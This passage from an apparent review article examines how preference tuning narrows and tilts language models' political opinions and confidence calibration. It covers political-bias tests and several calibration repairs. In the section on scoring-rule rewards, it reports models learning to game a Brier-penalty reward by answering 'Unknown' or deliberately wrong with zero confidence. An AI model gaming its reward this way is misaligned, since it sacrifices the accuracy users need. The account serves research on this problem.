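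These percentages measure how much simulated people differ from each other over a whole set of choices, so they are not comparable with the entropy of answers to one question. Part of the shortfall may also come from the descriptions rather than the models. In Chile, a simple rule that always picked the more popular proposal predicted 67.9% of real people's held-out choices, and adding their demographic traits raised this only to 68.7%. If such traits add so little to the prediction, a description made of them leaves out most of what makes people differ, and even an excellent simulator given only that description would probably produce too little variety.

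But the models also did worse than the information allowed. They agreed with the matching person on 53–61% of the same held-out choices, less often than the popularity rule did. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12–31% of their choices.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also found that a model's political divisions could become more realistic without its simulated people becoming more varied. Some prompts included the person's position on a numerical left–right scale. When the researchers labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right", the proposals that divided left from right in Qwen3 32B's answers became much more like those that divide real Chileans. With the proposals in their original order, the correlation rose from −0.44 to 0.41. But the simulated Chileans became even more alike. All the models in the study had instruction tuning, so its results can't isolate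 the effect of RLHF or post-training. Running the same choices through the models' base versions, where available, would show how much of the lack of variety comes from tuning.

Different models can also give similar answers to political questions. Barmettler compared the leading models of 19 families on the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire and found that pairs of models agreed 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for pairs of members of parliament from the same party. The models came from several countries, including China and the US, but neither a model's origin nor whether its weights were open predicted its position.

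The difference is larger than it looks if he used the same score here as for agreement with parties. That score squares the distance between two answers, so a respondent who always chose "yes" and another who always chose "rather yes" would still get 93.75%. On this scale, the average squared distance would be about a third smaller between models than between party colleagues.

Barmettler suspects that preference tuning caused the convergence, but he tested no base models. He also ran every model at a temperature of zero, so two models could give the same answer to every question even if one put nearly all its probability on those answers and the other split its probability almost evenly among the options.

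## Where the political direction comes from

Sharpening explains why a model's answers narrow, but not which answer they narrow toward. That can depend on the base model's training text, the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, the people who compare responses, the reward model and the developer's written rules. There is some evidence for each of these influences, but outsiders can't tell how much any of them contributed to a commercial model's political lean.

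### Pretraining text and supervised examples

Lerner and Yvon argue that a model's political lean is largely in place before tuning. Besides the European Parliament speeches, they tested party manifestos in ten languages. In each language, they ranked five families of parties by how well a model predicted their texts, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. If a model had no consistent favourites, every family would average about 2. Llama-3.1-70B produced these averages:

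| Party family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Social democrats ranked first and conservatives second, ahead of liberals and the parties further left. Nationalists ranked last. This looks more like an advantage for the traditional parties of both sides than a lean to the left. Tuning barely changed the averages. The perplexities of base and tuned models had a correlation of 0.99 across the parties in the European Parliament.

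Predicting a party's texts is not the same as sharing its opinions, however, so tuning could still have changed how these models answer surveys.

Lerner and Yvon also cite Ceron and colleagues, who ran a left–right classifier over English training data and found mostly left-leaning content in both pretraining and post-training data. This could tilt a model's answers to the left even if raters had no political preference, because typicality bias favours answers that are already common.

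The clearest evidence on supervised examples comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who found that a model's shift on immigration depended on the dataset used to tune it. The examples that made the model more neutral came from GPT-3.5, so one tuned model may pass its political tendencies to another that is trained on its text.

### The people who rate responses

OpenAI's tuned models best matched the answers of groups such as liberals and the well educated. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that these groups resembled the contractors who had rated responses for InstructGPT. Those contractors were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older, and the tuned models represented that age group poorly.

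The researchers warn that this resemblance does not establish the cause, because OpenAI has not published the data or the contractors behind its commercial models. The contractor traits they list don't include political views. The base models also represented people over 65 poorly, so a shortage of older raters can't be the whole explanation. Raters can pass on their politics only if the responses they compare differ politically, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired responses in standard preference data usually take similar stances.

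Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used simulated raters in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* to show that raters' politics can steer a model when the responses do differ. They took 500 OpinionQA questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely and had a model write eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users then each picked a best and a worst answer. Simulated Democrats always chose the answers with the most and the least support among real Democrats in Pew's surveys, and simulated Republicans did the same with Republican support.

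The researchers used DPO to train two copies of each model, one on feedback from a group that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback from a group that was 90% Republican. They tested both copies on 160 other questions with large partisan gaps. Averaged over five runs, the two copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all fifteen pairs, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average.

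However, the average political shift was modest. Figures the researchers used to set up a later simulation imply that the two copies' answers differed on average by only about 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points in net Democratic support, which is the share of Democrats who chose an answer minus the share of Republicans who did. Individual answers sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the feedback. The effect also depended on the training settings. When the researchers made one pass through the data instead of two and used a third of the learning rate, the copies gave different answers to only 3–4% of questions.

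Two copies can also give different answers by chance. The main experiment had no pairs trained on the same kind of feedback, but a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B included such pairs. When both copies learned from users who represented the general public, they differed on 3.8% of questions, compared with 31.9% when the feedback was fully partisan. Chance therefore seems to explain little of the difference, at least in that model.

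The smaller experiment gives weaker evidence that more feedback widens the gap. Disagreement rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. But the run that produced the 31.9% figure also used 20 users per question and differed only in its random seed. The five-point difference between these two runs is almost as large as each step in the apparent trend.

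Feedback on some subjects can change a model's answers on others. When the researchers removed all questions on one area, such as economic policy, from the training set, the two Qwen2.5-1.5B copies still differed on 34–40% of questions about that area, and the difference still followed party lines on average. The other two models showed this effect less consistently. In an exploratory run where the prompt named each user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the test questions. Feedback of this kind may partly explain why the commercial models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested were sensitive to the asker's politics.

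The experiment shows that raters' politics can set a model's political direction, but it doesn't show that this happened in GPT-4 or any other commercial model. Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90–10 split as a stress test. Their simulated partisans are unanimous because if 51% of a party supports an answer, every simulated member votes for it. Each copy of the model gave one answer per question, without sampling, so the results don't show how much its answers vary.

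Partisan feedback might still arise without anyone planning it. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If companies train on feedback from their own users, their raters could differ politically.

### Lean in reward models

A reward model can favour one side's political statements even if nobody has trained it on political preferences. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was larger in larger models,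 but these models also differed in their training data and methods.

They then trained reward models of their own to score true statements above false ones. The four training datasets were TruthfulQA, facts from Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They started with base models of three sizes that had no earlier training on human preferences. The reward models favoured the left-leaning statements in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and size.

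The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the baseline political effect from the researchers' regression plus the adjustment for that topic. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns come from different sets of reward models, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
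|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean in the truthfulness models. One was that the training data contained political material. They found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and in less than 1% of the other datasets, but the lean remained after they removed it. The other was that false statements and right-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by language models, but not consistently for the other three datasets.

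The left-leaning statements may sometimes have been closer to the scientific consensus, most obviously on climate change. But the truthfulness models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where a scientific consensus is much harder to identify. The test statements may also have contributed to the left lean, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have made the left-leaning statements sound more reasonable, despite instructions to match their style.

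If the lean is real, it weakens the case for blaming the raters. A reward model starts as a language model, so associations from pretraining may influence its scores on subjects that never appear in the data used to train it as a reward model. Even a small lean could have a large effect on the tuned model. If the 0.35-point gap for single statements on immigration also held for a model's answers, RLHF with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the left-leaning answer by about 33.

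### The developer's written rules

Developers can also reward a political style directly, whatever their raters prefer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses for matching a written list of traits. Since early 2024, these traits have included discussing politics without taking sides on controversial subjects and answering in a way that would not identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic requests similar behaviour in the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that Claude's constitution, the main statement of how the model should behave, also includes the principle of treating political viewpoints equally.

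Anthropic published its 2025 account of these rules as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI has a comparable rule in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rule commits ChatGPT to being objective by default, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains how the company tests this. The test has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A language model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the responses for five faults:

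- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user has not asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

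The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors asked users and found that they overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Many of the models became more neutral after a small change to the prompt.

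Anthropic's test compares responses to opposing requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and another for an essay against it. It has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, and separately records refusals and mentions of opposing views. The share of even-handed pairs in November 2025 was:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
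|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic says that a system prompt can noticeably change the result. The grader also affects the scores. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score changed most between graders. Even so, the Claude and GPT-5 graders agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar evaluation.

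Later Claude models score slightly higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from more equal treatment of requests for persuasion and for humorous political stories. OpenAI still cites its 2025 test, but its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) gives no new scores.

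### Even-handed but narrow answers

Neither company's test measures how much a model's answers vary when people ask it the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model answers every question about gun control with the same paragraph, which gives two arguments for stricter laws and two against. OpenAI's grader might find no personal opinion and no missing side, and conservative and liberal users would get equal treatment. But the entropy of the model's answers would be zero, and users would see only those four arguments.

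Another model might argue for stricter laws in half of its responses and against them in the other half. It would have no lean on average and would reflect a divided public much better than the first model. Yet OpenAI's test would penalise each response for covering only one side.

Written rules may even encourage narrow answers, because if a balanced answer earns the highest reward, sharpening favours it just as it would a partisan one. For example, if half the respondents to a survey question choose one end of a five-point scale and half choose the other, a model that always picks the midpoint gives an answer that no respondent gave.

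## Restoring calibration after tuning

An overconfident tuned model may still carry most of the information that made its base model calibrated. If tuning only sharpened the probabilities, a simple rescaling can restore calibration without retraining. If tuning sharpened the probabilities much more on some questions than on others, or changed which answer is most probable, rescaling cannot recover all of the base model's information. Researchers have tested repairs for both situations, mostly on models far smaller than GPT-4.

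### What one temperature can undo

A calibrated base model might give its top answer a probability of 60% on a set of hard two-option questions and be right 60% of the time. On an easy set, both figures might be 90%.

Suppose tuning cubes every probability and rescales. Confidence rises to 77% on the hard questions and 99.9% on the easy ones, and a temperature of 3 restores both sets exactly. Now suppose tuning raises the probabilities to the sixth power on hard questions, but only to the power 1.5 on easy ones:

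| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 90% |
| After uneven tuning | 92% | 96% |
| Then a temperature of 1.5 | 84% | 90% |
| Then a temperature of 3 | 69% | 75% |
| Then a temperature of 6 | 60% | 63% |

Any temperature that restores calibration on one set of questions worsens it on the other. Confidence is still higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, so it remains informative, but each set needs a different temperature to restore calibration.

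Adjusting the temperature can calibrate the tuned model, but it cannot restore the base model's ranking of answers. If the base model gave A 60% and the tuned model gives B 90%, no temperature will put A back on top. If B is right on 80% of such questions, a temperature of about 1.6 lowers the model's confidence in B from 90% to the correct 80%.

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training often changes which answer a model chooses. In the typical pair, the post-trained model and its base version chose different answers on 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and on 46.7% in MathQA, a set of maths word problems. Yet fitting one temperature per model and dataset brought the average expected calibration error (ECE) down to between 0.05 and 0.06. For the tuned Gemma 3 4B on MedMCQA, it fell from 0.504 to 0.029. Adjusting the temperature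 therefore works beyond Anthropic's early RLHF models, where a value of 2.5 repaired calibration, but the right value has to be found again for each model and kind of question.

### Using the base model as a reference

Finding the best temperature normally requires questions with known answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use unlabelled questions instead. They choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities on those questions closest to the base model's.

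Fitting the temperature on all questions makes the tuned model underconfident. If the base model gives A 60% and the tuned model prefers B, raising the temperature can only bring the tuned model closer to an even split, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. Enough of these questions make the overall temperature far too high. The base model's confidence also describes the accuracy of its own answer, not the different answer the tuned model gave. The researchers therefore drop every question on which the two models disagree.

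*SupportCal* keeps those questions but gives them less weight. A question gets more weight when the base model assigned the tuned model's answer nearly as high a probability as its own, and when other base models also support that answer. Compared with dropping the questions, this lowered the average ECE from 0.067 to 0.051 on MedMCQA and from 0.078 to 0.057 on MathQA.

The simpler method already works well. Luo, Wang and colleagues reduced the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, using a separate temperature for each subject. Ordinary temperature scaling with an answer key reached 0.098. (It minimises cross-entropy, so it need not give the lowest ECE.)

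They also tested the method on GPT-4o, a rare test on a GPT-4-class model. Because GPT-4o's base version is not public, they used the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070. A temperature applied only when computing confidence doesn't change the model's answers, so accuracy and helpfulness stay the same. But the questions used to set the temperature came from the same dataset as the test, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks. The method also needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold for reasoning models. For those models, outsiders can use only text-based fixes, such as moving the model's answer into the user's message.

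Someone who has both the base and tuned weights can blend them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) does this with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, measuring accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) at each step from the base model to the tuned one. Blending needs no training either, but unlike temperature scaling, it can change the model's answers.

### A temperature for each token

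Tuning sharpens a model's predictions unevenly, so the temperature used to correct them needs to vary. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add one small layer to a tuned model. The layer takes the model's internal state at each position in the text as input and predicts a temperature for the next token. The same temperature applies to every candidate token at that position, so their ranking never changes.

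The researchers trained this layer on general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, then tested it on unrelated tasks. The ECEs for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Test | No repair | One temperature | A temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The single temperature does much worse here than in the work on MedMCQA, probably because of the data used to fit it. Few tokens in an ordinary answer carry factual content, so the other tokens largely determine the best overall temperature.

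The layer's training loss also matters, perhaps more than the varying temperature. Like cross-entropy, the loss rewards higher confidence in the model's top token when it matches the reference text, but when the top token is wrong, it pulls the probabilities towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary. With plain cross-entropy, the per-token method only reached 0.226 on MMLU, so the new loss accounts for more than two-thirds of the method's advantage over the single temperature. Testing a single temperature with the same loss would be a useful comparison.

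Accuracy did not change. The original model writes the response and the extra layer only corrects the confidence, so helpfulness should not suffer. The gains were uneven. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Qwen-7B-Chat fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues retrain the tuned model itself. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning uses 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, and raises the probability of the correct letter with ordinary cross-entropy. They tested the result on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions that played no part in the training. The table gives ECEs for the top answer:

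| Model | Same sources: tuned | One temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: tuned | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

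Fine-tuning restores calibration better than a single temperature on familiar questions, but on ARC-Challenge it does so for only two of the four models. The result on familiar questions also depends on the measure. When the probabilities of all four letters are scored separately, the single temperature has the lower error for every model.

Accuracy rose slightly in all four models, on both kinds of question. This is also one of the few repairs that has been tested for its effect on helpfulness. GPT-4 chose the repaired model's responses over the original's between 46% and 62% of the time, so the fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce the gains from preference tuning. The researchers did not test the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

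They explain when such a repair should work in terms of an accuracy threshold. Consider the most accurate model that has no calibration error, and call its accuracy ACC*. They call the range below that accuracy the calibratable regime, where a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it is the non-calibratable regime, where some error is unavoidable. Their bound for the calibratable regime is

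$$0 \le \mathrm{ECE} \le \mathrm{TCE} \le 2\,(\mathrm{ACC}^* - \mathrm{ACC})$$

where TCE, the target calibration error, is the average gap between the model's option probabilities and those of the ideal model. The last step holds for at least one model at each level of accuracy, not for every model. With a threshold of 60%, for example, some model with 50% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.2.

The proofs assume that a model can represent any probability distribution over responses, but if so, it is hard to see how any model could be in the non-calibratable regime. A model that is right on 85% of questions could keep all its answers and give each a probability of 85%, which would bring its top-answer ECE to zero without changing its accuracy. The threshold must therefore come from what real networks can learn, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that working it out for a given architecture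 is an open problem.

Their experiments do show a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In a second version, the model also learns to predict the text of the questions, and a penalty pulls its confidence towards the measured accuracy of each confidence bin. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on familiar sources from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler version. The accuracy gain is surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions, but most of it did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, where accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

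### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

The supervised training that cut Qwen3-4B's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 applies the same idea to a wider range of tasks. Xie and colleagues took 5,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks, including maths problems and trivia. For tasks with written answers, they used self-distillation, which means sampling the model's own solutions and training on the correct ones.

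That precaution was essential, because training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, which are written in a different style, lowered the model's accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks rose from 78% to 82%, although accuracy on TriviaQA fell by about two points.

The better confidence scores were also useful for deciding when the model should look up documents. Xie and colleagues let it do so for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With the threshold at 0.7, the model looked up 58% of the questions and got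 95% of the accuracy gain it would have gotten from looking up all of them.

The evidence behind the headline figure is narrow. The researchers trained and tested on the same seven benchmarks, and for written answers the training included examples of the same yes-or-no judgement that they later scored. They did not test helpfulness in conversation, and they restored calibration in only one model, which has 4 billion parameters.

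Both repairs use supervised training, which He and colleagues found can itself cause overconfidence. The results may differ because of the training data. He and colleagues' clearest example involved training on an unrelated task, while the repairs mostly train on the same kind of question used in testing, where cross-entropy gives the best reason to expect calibration.

### Proper scoring rules in the reward

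A developer can also try to prevent the damage during reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer followed by a confidence q, and pay it

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

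$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is largest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Leng and colleagues' adjusted rewards do not ensure that the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The balance between the two terms is delicate. A model can always avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table compares the expected reward for doing that with the reward for an honest attempt:

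| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 70% chance | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the penalty | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |

With the double penalty, giving up earns a model more reward on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn to do this. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards, the Brier penalty alone drove its accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. The double penalty had the same effect on one set of maths problems but did no harm on another. It hardly changed accuracy on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several passages. But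 when the researchers removed two passages at random from each question, it lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Some models trained with unsafe rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The single penalty kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

Damani and colleagues tested the single penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the base model. They trained on HotpotQA after removing some of the passages needed for the answers. The "outside" columns are averages over six other datasets:

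| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Outside accuracy | Outside ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on other tasks. On those other tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the base model. The new reward made it much better, although an ECE of 0.21 is still high. The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the model trained with the new reward still had an ECE of only 0.09 on HotpotQA, whereas asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis only lowered its ECE to 0.34.

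In a version of the model trained on maths problems, a short supervised warm-up on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on tasks outside its training from 51% to 44%. The researchers did not test helpfulness in conversation.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes them compete, so their method, DCPO, uses separate rewards. It trains the solution tokens only on whether the answer is correct, and the confidence tokens only on how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target combines whether that solution is correct with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same problem.

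They compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, averaging over five maths benchmarks. DCPO was correct 60.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.128, while Damani and colleagues' combined reward gave 56.5% and 0.139. Ordinary GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy when the model did not have to state its confidence. When it did, GRPO's accuracy was 57.4% and its ECE was 0.372. The combined reward was therefore about four points less accurate than GRPO without stated confidence, but only about one point less accurate than GRPO with it, much as Damani and colleagues had found.

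Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target rather than the squared distance. Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts and cannot tell which of them are right. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 85% after a correct attempt and 35% after a wrong one. The model then minimises the average distance by always stating 85%, which is overconfident. Calibration still improved in the experiments, perhaps because the model could partly tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

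DCPO also kept GRPO's accuracy on programming tasks and lowered the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. However, Ma and colleagues trained separately for maths and for programming, and tested each only in the field it was trained on. They did not measure the effect on general helpfulness, and they used only this 8-billion-parameter model.

All these rewards act on the number the model writes down and don't prevent its answer probabilities from sharpening. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that acts directly on the answer probabilities, in a small model that chooses among fixed options. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that choice. If A is correct on 70% of similar questions and B on 30%, choosing A brings a higher average reward than choosing B until the model's probability for A reaches 70%. At that point the average reward for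 both is zero, and the reward no longer favors further sharpening.

On average, training then follows the slope of the Brier score, even though the only feedback is whether the sampled choice was correct. Over three runs, the average ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for supervised training, and accuracy was almost the same. This shows that reinforcement learning need not sharpen a model's answer distribution, but a chatbot does not choose from a short fixed list of answers, and its probabilities are spread over many wordings.

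## Widening the spread of opinions, and whether a model should have one

A developer who wants to widen a model's range of opinions must first decide what its answers should match, because a question such as how to reduce income inequality has no right answer. The possible targets can conflict. Repairs to calibration don't have this problem, because factual questions have right answers.

### Three kinds of pluralism

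Sorensen and colleagues describe three targets, which they call Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. An imaginary survey from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* helps to tell them apart. In it, 55% of people say the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, 20% say education and job training, 15% say a universal basic income, and 10% say lower taxes on the wealthy.

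An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support. A minimum of 5% would include all four policies, while a minimum of 12% would exclude the tax cuts. A badly drawn window can create false balance, where a fringe view appears equal to a well-supported one.

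A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request, so a user who asks for the case for a universal basic income gets it. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. Requests that use broad labels such as "conservative" can also produce stereotypes.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 55% of that population would recommend a higher minimum wage and 10% would recommend tax cuts, the model would recommend them in 55% and 10% of its responses. This is the closest counterpart to calibration, with people's opinions in place of correct answers. But it is unclear which population a general product like ChatGPT should match, and there are no survey data for many open-ended questions.

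No model can meet all three targets with the same response. A model that always presents all four policies does not match a survey in which each person chose one. OpinionQA's representativeness score measures only the distributional target, so a low score is a fault only if the model is meant to match a population's opinions.

### When one answer is better than several

Casper and colleagues use an example to show that narrowing the range of a model's answers can be useful. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes. It could answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, or it could always answer "probably". With the varied answers, one user in ten gets a "no" that is probably wrong, and no user learns that there is any doubt. If the model's confidence is accurate, these answers are right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Always answering "probably"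 removes the variety but gives every user more information.

The example supports narrowing only if the one remaining answer expresses the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models rarely hedge, so the answer that remains after tuning may well be a plain "yes".

A model can convey a range of political opinions by covering several views in one response, much as it can convey uncertainty by saying "probably". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that ordinary alignment is compatible with this approach, called Overton pluralism, because longer responses typically include a few perspectives. Llama 2's chat version gives two-sided answers, which fits this argument. Sorensen and colleagues are less sure, because people also tend to prefer assertive responses, which could push models away from covering several views.

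Narrowing can also filter out mistakes. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* notes that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. If all of it were noise and raters were equally reliable, each would choose the worse response about a quarter of the time. A model that reproduced the spread of their choices would err as often, while one that followed the majority would usually avoid the error.

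Some tasks call for predictable behaviour, and Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as an example. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which examines book reviews and computer code, finds that narrowing a model's output makes it produce efficient code more often but is more dangerous where people need a range of opinions.

### What people lose when the range narrows

The clearest loss is in survey research. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes how simulated respondents could help researchers pilot a questionnaire or decide which groups to sample more heavily. A model that makes a divided group look unanimous would mislead researchers on both tasks, and the studies of simulated respondents above found far too little variety in the answers.

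A model also talks to many more people than any one commentator. If it gives the minimum-wage answer 99% of the time, nearly everyone who asks about inequality will get the same recommendation, even though 45% of people in the imaginary survey prefer something else. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* warns that this could reinforce dominant views at the expense of minority ones. The concern is plausible, but comparing a model's answers with a survey cannot show whether those answers change anyone's mind.

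Casper and colleagues object to how preference tuning narrows the range of opinions. They cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% between raters, or between raters and researchers, and point out that standard methods treat the remaining disagreement as noise. When that disagreement reflects real differences in values, using a single reward model favors the majority. They also note that some preferences, such as a balance of men and women among the characters in a model's stories, concern the whole set of outputs and can't be satisfied by any single response.

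Matching public opinion more closely does not always improve a model. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that represented human opinion perfectly could also reproduce human prejudices, and that matching some groups more closely might mean matching racist views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting a distributional model to reasonable answers, but someone would then have to decide which popular opinions to exclude.

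### Steering a model towards a group

The simplest way to get a different opinion from a model is to describe the person who should hold it. This brought only modest gains in Santurkar and colleagues' steering experiment, even though they kept whichever of their three prompts worked best on each question, which they could do only because they already had the survey results.

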